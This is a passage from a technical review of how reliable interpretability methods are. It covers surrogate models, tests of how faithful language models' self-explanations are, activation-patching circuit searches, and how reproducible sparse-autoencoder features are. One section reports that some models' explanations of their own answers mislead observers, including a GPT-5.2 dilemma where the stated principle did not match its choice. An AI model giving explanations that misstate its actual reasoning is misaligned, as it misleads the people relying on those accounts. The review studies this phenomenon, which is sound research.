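When fidelity and stability are both high, as for the power plant, the coefficients summarise the model well on inputs like those in the sample. A reader can trust both the predictions and the individual coefficients only in this case, and only for such inputs.

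Low fidelity with high stability suggests that the surrogate is misspecified, which resampling alone does not reveal. The bike-sharing coefficients hardly change between samples, but they do not explain 60% of the variance in the forest's outputs. The analyst needs a more flexible surrogate, such as one with curves or interactions between features.

When fidelity is fairly high and stability is low, the surrogate's predictions are more trustworthy than its account of what each feature does. Correlated features are one cause. If two features have a correlation of $\rho$, a small error in estimating how strongly each one tracks the output can shift weight from one to the other, magnified by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$, which is 100 at a correlation of 0.99. The shift barely affects predictions while the features move together, but on unfamiliar inputs where they don't, the predictions depend on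 which feature has the weight.

An overall stability score can also hide differences between coefficients. In one example from the California data, stability was 0.990 for median income but 0.149 for average occupancy, the second most important feature by Shapley value. A reader could safely report that higher income raises the forest's predictions, but not whether higher occupancy raises or lowers them.

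None of the seven datasets had both low fidelity and clearly low stability. With that combination, neither the surrogate's predictions nor its coefficients would be worth interpreting.

These scores are probably somewhat too high, because Kim and colleagues measured this fidelity on the same sample they used to fit the surrogate. When they measured it on held-out data, in a separate experiment with artificial outcomes, the California figure averaged 0.221 with a spread of 0.959. Since $R^2$ can't exceed 1, a spread that wide means some surrogates did worse than always predicting the forest's average output. The bootstrap also keeps the model and the chosen features fixed, so it doesn't capture variation from retraining or from choosing different features.

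### Letting an observer make the predictions

An observer can use an explanation in words to predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with language models that explain their own answers. Each explanation covered a single answer, but the same design works for global explanations.

In one task, a model reads a patient's details, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then find a real patient whose record differs in at most two details. Another language model, the observer, predicts the first model's answer for this new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the observer's possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

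$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

This is the same calculation as for the surrogate with 94% fidelity, except that the baseline is now the observer's own guess.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. No model could have reached 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew its most likely answer would have closed 78% of the gap, while the explanations closed 36%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained its choice with a principle of not intervening. With the men and the women swapped, it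 chose to swerve into the men.

The most informative check replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap and the borrowed ones closed 31.7%. In the other families, the difference was only 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. The models' own explanations seem to contain something specific to them, but most of the gain comes from information that another model could supply, such as which symptoms usually matter. Anyone who tests a global explanation this way should include the same control, by giving some observers an explanation of a different model trained for the same task. They should also choose the observer carefully, because a weak one may fail to use a correct explanation.

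### Same outputs, different workings

An explanation can predict a model's outputs perfectly without showing how the model computes them. For example, one program can add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time, while another computes $n(n+1)/2$. Their outputs are identical for every $n$, so nobody can tell from inputs and outputs which program is running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the open problems of interpretability research. A simplified stand-in for a model may reach the same outputs by a different computation, so a mechanism missing from the stand-in may still exist in the model.

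This objection doesn't matter for some purposes. An auditor who wants to know which applicants a bank's model refuses can rely on a surrogate that agrees with the model on such applicants, even if the two work differently inside. The objection is serious when someone wants to claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, use an internal feature as a warning signal, or change the model's behaviour by editing its components. It also matters for predictions beyond the tested inputs, because models that agree on every tested input may follow different rules elsewhere, as the bracket networks did.

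Those networks also show that an internal pattern can predict behaviour without producing it. Li and colleagues found attention heads that track where a string breaks the nesting rule. Networks whose heads did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones, which their outputs on familiar strings couldn't reveal. The researchers then forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly. Networks with heads that always focus on the violations got worse at applying the rule, as expected. But networks with heads whose focus depends on how the string ends got better at it, so those heads had been hindering use of the rule, even though their presence predicted it.

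Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on new inputs is worthwhile even when the explanation is wrong about the mechanism. That is reasonable for someone who only needs to know whether a network will fail on unfamiliar data. But an engineer who wanted to weaken the nesting rule might have disabled the heads that predicted it, and in some of these networks that would have strengthened the rule.

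## Do interventions inside the model single out one explanation?

Li and colleagues had to change what some attention heads did to discover that those heads hindered the nesting rule. Such interventions give evidence about a model's workings that inputs and outputs can't provide, and researchers use them to find circuits. If interventions always led to the same circuit, they would settle which explanation is right.

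### Patching one pair of sentences

The main technique is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use pairs such as "The keys on the cabinet", which a language model should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". They call the first sentence clean and the second corrupted. Let the output score be the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is", and suppose it is 0.8 for the clean sentence and −0.6 for the corrupted one. To test one connection between two components, the analyst does the following:

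1. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and save the value that passes along the connection.
2. Run the model on the clean sentence, but put the saved value into that connection and let everything after it recompute.
3. Subtract the clean score from the new score.

If the new score is 0.5, the effect is −0.3, so the connection carries some information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the score stays at 0.8, changing this connection alone made no difference.

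Patching can detect only what differs between the two sentences, so the result depends on which contrast the analyst chooses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in values from an Italian translation locates those that deal with the language.

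### From scores to a circuit

A circuit should describe a whole task, so the analyst repeats the procedure on $n$ sentence pairs and averages the effects of each connection $e$:

$$\hat S(e)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[Y_i(\text{patched at }e)-Y_i(\text{clean})\big],$$

where $Y_i$ is the output score on pair $i$. The circuit then consists of the connections whose averages are furthest from zero, for example the top 200.

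Exact patching is slow because every connection needs its own run on every pair. Even the language model GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each connection's value by the slope of the output at the clean value. This fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is $\min(z,1)$, and the connection's value $z$ is 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the slope at $z=2$ is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG, which averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. With the points 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the average slope is 0.4 and the estimated effect is −0.8, much closer to the true effect of −1.

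To check a finished circuit, they run the model on clean sentences but give every connection outside the circuit its corrupted value. Circuit faithfulness is the change in output that the circuit reproduces, divided by the full model's change:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

Here $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's average scores on clean and corrupted sentences, and $m$ is the score with only the circuit left clean. With $b=0.8$, $b'=-0.6$ and $m=0.66$, faithfulness is $1.26/1.4=0.9$. An empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that normally work against the right answer.

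Because $m$ is an average, a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others can still score 1. Circuit error checks each input separately. It is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers:

$$CE=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf 1\big[f_C(x)\neq f(x)\big],$$

where $D$ is the dataset and $f_C$ is the model with only circuit $C$ intact. This is the expected disagreement used for surrogates, with a penalty of 1 for each different answer.

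Overlap with a known circuit can't replace either measure. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG both recovered most of the components in reference circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. A nearly correct circuit can still be unfaithful if it lacks one essential connection.

### How much circuits vary with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the stability of circuits found with EAP-IG. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was trained further to follow instructions, on the "Mary and John" task, subject–verb agreement and the later-year task (Greater-Than). For each model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the sentence pairs, found a circuit from each, and compared the circuits. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

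| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Newly generated dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An index of 0.561 means two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The model was the same each time, so the disagreement can't come from differences between retrained models.

The paraphrasing row leaves out the agreement task, on which both Llama models had very high errors. The bootstrap results have an average overlap of 0.43 and an average error of 0.38 over the five combinations of model and task included in the paraphrasing row. The gap in stability is therefore wider than in the table, and the gap in error is somewhat narrower.

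Méloux and colleagues infer that the general mechanism survives rewording better than sampling noise. But a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset, so the two should give similar results. On the "Mary and John" task, the circuits from Llama-3.2-1B had an average error of 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way. The results are therefore stronger evidence that circuits vary than that one kind of change matters more than another.

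On the agreement task, circuits from two models looked stable when the datasets changed, but only the circuit from GPT-2 small usually gave the same answer as its model. That circuit was identical every time, and its error was only 6%. The circuits from Llama-3.2-1B had a Jaccard index of 0.80, but they gave a different answer from the model on 77% of inputs.

To find the source of the variation, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact patching effects in GPT-2 small on two of the tasks. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across sentence pairs was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean. A connection can matter more for some sentences than for others, for instance if the model uses different circuits for different sentence templates, so the variation in the exact effects isn't an error. The additional variation under EAP comes from the approximation.

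Averaging over many pairs reduces both kinds of variation. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the two are equal. But even a small error can change which connections make the cut-off, and therefore the circuit. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.050 and 0.048, and there is room for only one of them. At 5%, their standard errors are about 0.0025 even with exact patching, so different samples will often rank them differently. With enough sentence pairs the ranking would stop changing, but EAP could still get it wrong if its bias favoured the weaker connection.

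Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting circuit stability over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8, though they say a principled threshold needs wider discussion. Of the eight combinations of task and model in their bootstrap results, only the agreement task in GPT-2 small passes. They also caution that they studied only EAP and related methods on three simple tasks, and that the Jaccard index counts every connection equally. A circuit with a stable core could therefore score low because its less important connections keep changing.

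### Different circuits with the same error

Circuits can also differ when the data stay fixed. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for each task and compared the results with a median circuit. These are the results for Greater-Than:

| Search setting | Connections | Circuit error | Jaccard index with median circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, patching in average values | 28 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
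| EAP-IG, standard | 16 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Slope at the clean and corrupted inputs only | 16 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| EAP | 23 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating internal activations | 17 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, taking the median score over pairs | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, patching in averages for each word position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

Five of the circuits have an error of 0.20, but their overlap with the median circuit ranges from 0.09 to 0.57. An analyst who looked only at circuit error would have no reason to prefer any of the five.

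Some of the disagreement comes only from differences in circuit size. The median circuit has 28 connections, and the standard EAP-IG circuit's index of 0.57 is 16/28, so that circuit lies entirely inside the median one. The circuit with 10 connections also differs in content, because it shares only three connections with the median circuit. If all 10 were shared, its index would be 10/28, or 0.36.

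But equal errors don't mean that the five circuits are equally good explanations. An empty circuit can also have a fairly low error, because the model sometimes gives the same answer to the corrupted sentence as to the clean one. The five circuits also had the same average distance between their output probabilities and the full model's, to two significant figures. On the "Mary and John" task, five circuits with 3 to 12 connections all had an error of 0.69. This suggests that such tiny circuits hardly change the corrupted run, so their error is about the same as an empty circuit's. Their normalised faithfulness would show whether this is true, because an empty circuit scores 0 on that measure.

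In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for alternative circuits. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the "Mary and John" task and added a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Random circuits of those sizes would have an index of about 2%. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every sentence. When either circuit was removed instead, the rest of the model was right about 46% of the time, no better than guessing.

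Chen and colleagues also ran 20 searches with the penalty and found only 11 connections common to all 20 circuits. The circuits could still be similar, because a connection that each search had an 80% chance of finding would appear in all 20 circuits only about 1% of the time.

The number of alternatives also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit has to reproduce. In the "Mary and John" task, it only has to rank one of two names above the other. With another search method, the overlap between circuits optimised for this ranking (their Jaccard index) was as low as 0.064, but it never fell below 0.34 for circuits optimised to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The stricter requirement rules out many alternatives, though not all.

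### Two paths that are each enough

The small network described earlier, in which components A and B both copy a yes/no input and the output is yes if either says yes, shows why a search may have no single answer to find. Take "yes" as the clean input and "no" as the corrupted one. The analyst can patch in either direction:

| Intervention | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put values from the "no" run into the "yes" run | still yes | still yes | becomes no |
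| Put values from the "yes" run into the "no" run | becomes yes | becomes yes | becomes yes |

Heimersheim and Nanda call the intervention in the top row noising, which tests whether a component is necessary, and the one in the bottom row denoising, which tests whether it is sufficient. If an analyst noises one component at a time, A and B both have an effect of zero, so a search based on those scores would leave both out.

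A circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B each have a faithfulness of 1 and a circuit error of 0, so neither measure can distinguish between them. The full table does show how the network works, because only an "either is enough" arrangement produces this pattern. The ambiguity arises because the analyst looks for one sufficient set of components instead of asking how the components combine.

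*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this situation overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks, because many neurons in a layer act at once and some have similar effects. Chen and colleagues found a related case in GPT-2. When they removed any one of three particular connections, accuracy on the "Mary and John" task stayed at 99.8% or more. When they removed any two, it fell to about 31%, so testing the connections only one at a time would not have shown their joint importance.

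If a group of neurons is small enough, an analyst can test every subset. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* for groups of 12 neurons in three small language models, measuring the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. When Yavuz copied in the neurons' values from a run on a simpler question, who the main character is, the answer changed from "Scar" to "Simba".

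Across the models, patching the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model slightly preferred the right answer before patching, but in only 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this difference needs a fresh test. Testing every subset isn't possible for a whole model, because each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets.

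Yavuz's other experiment shows that the result can depend on the type of intervention. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Those values were nearly the same for every question, so although the model relied on these neurons, there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

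### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations would pass the usual tests if an analyst could try them all. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then listed every possible circuit, ran each one as a network on its own, and found 85 with a circuit error of zero.

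A circuit still needs an interpretation, which here means assigning a logical operation to each neuron. XOR can be computed as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". These are different algorithms because their intermediate steps differ. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each that were consistent with their neurons' activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

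Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for the neurons that carry it out. To test a match, they take an intermediate value from a run on one input and insert it into a run on another, in both the algorithm and the network. The match is perfect if the two outputs agree after every swap. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This is the most direct evidence that an explanation can pass every intervention without being the only one that does.

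It is easy to find explanations that fit a network with two yes/no inputs, because they have to be right in only four cases. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for a proposed algorithm. Some of the alternatives may differ only trivially, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Still, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one.

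These numbers don't transfer directly to language models. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 could continue it.

### Noise, or several correct descriptions?

In the 2026 variance study, Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Non-identifiability would produce the low overlaps they found between circuits, but limited data and approximation error could too. An analyst can check for sampling noise by finding circuits on larger and larger datasets. If noise is the cause, the circuits should converge, but more data won't help to choose between circuits that fit equally well.

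*Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit's structure stays the same under limited changes to the dataset. That would help with sampling noise, but in the two-path network, a circuit containing only A could have this guarantee even though a circuit containing only B would be an equally good explanation.

Another reply is that different circuits may be partial descriptions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia language models and a copying task. The model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence, and has to continue it. They searched for circuits separately on rarer and more common words, three times each. Even on words of similar frequency, the overlap between circuits from different searches ranged from about 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest.

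The circuits for rare and common words differed slightly more than that, but mostly in replaceable connections around a common core, which is evidence against a separate mechanism for each. Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one group of words provided 81% to 97% as much benefit on the others, and few of them reappeared in repeated searches. Connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in all but the smallest model. The researchers also trained small networks that did use different components for two rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

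Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports less reassuring results for GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. Mahale ran the search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and obtained a circuit from 7,561 of them. The median Jaccard index between two circuits was 4%. The circuits' agreement on which sentences they got right was also close to chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If these circuits were interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences.

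But many of the circuits were poor descriptions. A third had only 10 connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes were right about half the time, so low agreement is expected. Size also limits the overlap, since a circuit with 10 connections can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001 with one of 10,000. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size. In 27% of these comparisons, the two circuits still placed the behaviour mainly in different parts of the model, such as the early layers instead of the late ones. The measure used to evaluate the circuits had a large effect on where they placed the behaviour, but the sample of sentences had almost none, so a bootstrap with fixed settings would have missed most of this disagreement.

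Whether alternative circuits are a problem depends on how the explanation will be used. Méloux and colleagues (2025) note that an explanation used only for prediction or control may not need to be unique. That is reasonable for prediction, since a circuit containing only A predicts the two-path network perfectly. But control can require knowing about both paths, because an engineer who knew only about A and disabled it to stop the network from answering yes would find that the output hadn't changed.

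## Do features that reappear across training runs belong to the model?

A circuit consists of components that the model already has, but the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary come from a second network, which researchers train on the model's activations, starting from random numbers. If different starting numbers lead to different features, no single run can have found the definitive set of the model's features. Even a feature that reappears in every run does not necessarily belong to the model.

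One common type, the TopK autoencoder, rewrites a list of activations $x$ as

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(Ex+e),\qquad \hat x=Dz+d.$$

The encoder $E$ scores how strongly each feature is present, and TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder $D$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training adjusts $E$ and $D$ in small steps to bring $\hat x$ closer to $x$. There are many solutions that no small change can improve, and the initial values of $E$ and $D$ affect which one a run reaches.

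### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one dictionary may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers therefore match features by the cosine similarity of their directions, usually with a threshold of 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. Matches at that level are very unlikely to occur by chance, because in a layer with 768 activations, even the best match among 32,768 random directions would rarely exceed 0.2.

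The simplest rule pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but then two features can claim the same partner. Suppose the cosines are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

A1 and A2 are both nearest to B1. One-to-one matching uses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which is A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 (1.70, against 1.25 for the alternative). The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possible pairing.

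Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of this rule. They matched features one-to-one, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings chose the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. They trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger dictionary of 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Matching by nearest neighbour gave almost the same share, so the one-to-one rule doesn't explain the low numbers.

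With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell whether the feature was active in a passage 86.5% of the time. The feature's cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. Failing to reappear is therefore weak evidence that a feature is meaningless. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

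More training data makes features more consistent, but reconstruction becomes good long before the features stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Yet at 25 million tokens, the autoencoders preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did.

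Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, autoencoders trained on part of the data and on all of it will approach the same features as the data grow. Two of these conditions are that training finds the best solution and that the features are identifiable, meaning that all the best solutions contain the same ones. More data can't make either condition true, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that real dictionaries will ever agree.

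### What the reappearing features do

The largest study of individual features is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which introduced the reappearance probability described earlier. The researchers trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Features reappeared more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

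To find out which features matter, the researchers removed some from the reconstruction and measured the damage. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for unstable features being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones). Removing the stable features still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next token when the researchers put the altered reconstruction back into the model.

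The reconstruction result is partly expected, because training most strongly favours the directions that reduce reconstruction error most. The result for predictions is better evidence that stable features matter to the model, since the autoencoders weren't trained on those predictions. Stability also helped distinguish a trained network from a null one. In GPT-2 with random weights, a far smaller share of features was stable, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly.

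Unstable features also respond more often than stable ones to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

But the share of stable features depends heavily on the type of autoencoder, even for the same layer of the same model:

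| Type | Active features per token | Variance reproduced | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

An analyst who chose by stability alone would pick the ReLU autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations least accurately. The trade-off between stability and reconstruction isn't strict, because JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, is clearly more stable than TopK and reconstructs the activations nearly as well.

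The researchers also pooled the features from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reproduced nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. The training also made some of its features less likely to reappear in other runs, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction and aren't just noise. Training ordinary TopK autoencoders for longer didn't remove the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

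### One subspace with many valid sets of features

A feature can fail to reappear even when every run has found the same structure. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, which lies in a plane within the much larger space of activations. One autoencoder might learn three features pointing to midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., which are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another might learn 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m., at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can represent every time of day by adding positive amounts of at most two features. For example, if $u_\alpha$ is the direction at angle $\alpha$, then

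$$u_{60}=u_0+u_{120},$$

so the first autoencoder represents 4 a.m. as equal parts midnight and 8 a.m. If the times in the data are spread evenly around the circle, neither set has an advantage in accuracy or in the number of active features. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of the features match.

The plane is an example of a subspace, the set of all points that can be reached by combining a group of directions. Both sets of features identify the plane correctly, which is good evidence that the model represents time there, but not that it has an "8 a.m. feature." To remove information about the time of day, an engineer would need to remove the whole plane.

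*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. The main directions of one run's unstable features also captured most of the variation among the unstable features of other runs. That result alone could be misleading, because a run's unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any direction's squared length. The researchers found more convincing evidence by training a simple classifier to recognise one run's unstable features from their directions. It did nearly as well on other runs as on the one it was trained on. Unstable features therefore tend to occupy the same region in every run, even though their individual directions change.

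The same pattern appeared in artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. The autoencoders reliably found features whose directions could lie anywhere in the space, but rarely agreed on those confined to one shared plane. This shows that ambiguity within a subspace is enough to cause instability, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain all the unstable features of GPT-2.

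### When runs agree because they started together

If instability is a problem, one solution is to restrict which features an autoencoder can learn. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every feature to stay close to a weighted average of real activations. In their version for large datasets, feature $i$ is

$$d_i=\sum_j w_{ij}c_j+\lambda_i,$$

where the $c_j$ are up to 32,000 typical activations that the K-means algorithm picks out, the weights $w_{ij}$ are positive or zero and add up to 1, and $\lambda_i$ is a small correction.

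They tested this on the vision model DINOv2. They trained each type of autoencoder four times, matched features one-to-one between runs, and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. The average was 0.927 for the archetypal autoencoders and 0.542 for ordinary TopK ones, and both reproduced about 89% of the variance. This looks like a large gain in stability with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy.

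Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the gain to initialization. K-means gives the same $c_j$ whenever the data and the seed are the same. In the published code, each feature starts with all its weight on one $c_j$ and no correction, so $d_i=c_i$. Two such runs therefore start with identical dictionaries, and their agreement after training may just be left over from initialization.

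To separate the two explanations, they trained pairs of autoencoders with and without the shared start and with and without the archetypal constraint. They measured the distance between two dictionaries as one minus the average cosine after one-to-one matching:

| Set-up | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance reproduced | Distance, Pythia 160M | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
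| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary autoencoders agreed best when they started from the same point. Adding the constraint made the runs diverge more and the reconstructions worse, especially for the language model. Brzozowski and Chung present the last row as two ablations, one that removes the constraint from an archetypal autoencoder and one that gives an ordinary autoencoder the K-means start. They note that these are the same computation, so the identical results count as one piece of evidence.

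They tested the missing combination, an archetypal autoencoder with a random start, in a separate experiment on Pythia 160M, measuring each feature's distance to its nearest neighbour in the other run. The archetypal dictionaries began about 0.88 apart and were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens. Ordinary dictionaries with random starts reached about 0.17. The runs moved closer together under the archetypal constraint, but more slowly than without it.

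These experiments used one class of images (rabbits), one layer of one small language model, and default settings. The constraint might help elsewhere, for instance on the full ImageNet collection that Fel and colleagues used, but the published comparison can't show this because only the archetypal runs shared a starting dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the constraint has other benefits, such as features that are easier to relate to real examples.

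They found a second problem, in the way researchers measure agreement. Cosine similarity compares angles as seen from zero, but a model's activations often cluster around an average $\mu$ far from zero. Suppose each feature is $\mu$ plus its own part $\delta$, and the parts of different features are unrelated. The cosine between two different features is then about

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+\|\delta\|^2}.$$

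If $\mu$ is more than about one and a half times as long as $\delta$, two features that share only the average will pass the 0.7 threshold. When Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation, the average cosine among the K-means points fell from 0.362 to 0.002 for Pythia and from 0.298 to about zero for DINOv2. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which would remove the effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. That code may differ from the code that produced the published numbers. The objection about the shared start doesn't depend on whether the data were standardised, because the experiments in the table used centred activations.

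### Agreement and convergence

Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for agreement at the end of training and "stabilization" for convergence from different starts. Only convergence shows that the data led the runs to a common answer. An easy way to check for it is to record the distance between two dictionaries throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, the runs have converged. If it is zero from the beginning, the comparison doesn't test whether they would converge.

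Other results may also depend on autoencoders starting from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that this was true of every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. They suspect this is why another group could match features so well between neighbouring layers.

The autoencoders in the study of training data by Ghosh and colleagues probably also began from the same random numbers. They give three examples of matched features, and in two of them the features have the same position in both dictionaries (2,782 and 1,507). With independent starts, a single such coincidence would have a chance of less than one in ten thousand. If the autoencoders did share a start, truly independent runs might agree less than the reported 2% to 29%.

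Convergence is stronger evidence than agreement, but a bias in the training objective can still lead every run to the same wrong features. In the comparison by Fel and colleagues, the most stable method was convex NMF, an older way of building dictionaries. Its runs agreed closely, with an average cosine of 0.933, but its dictionaries reproduced only 55% of the variance.

The same caution applies to methods that perform better. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces each feature's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of exactly 1, which removes some of the freedom that lets runs differ. Dictionaries from different seeds became more alike, and reconstruction generally improved. The better reconstruction suggests that the constraint suits the activations. Greater agreement alone would not suggest this, because any constraint that leaves fewer possible dictionaries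 can increase agreement.

### Using the model's own neurons

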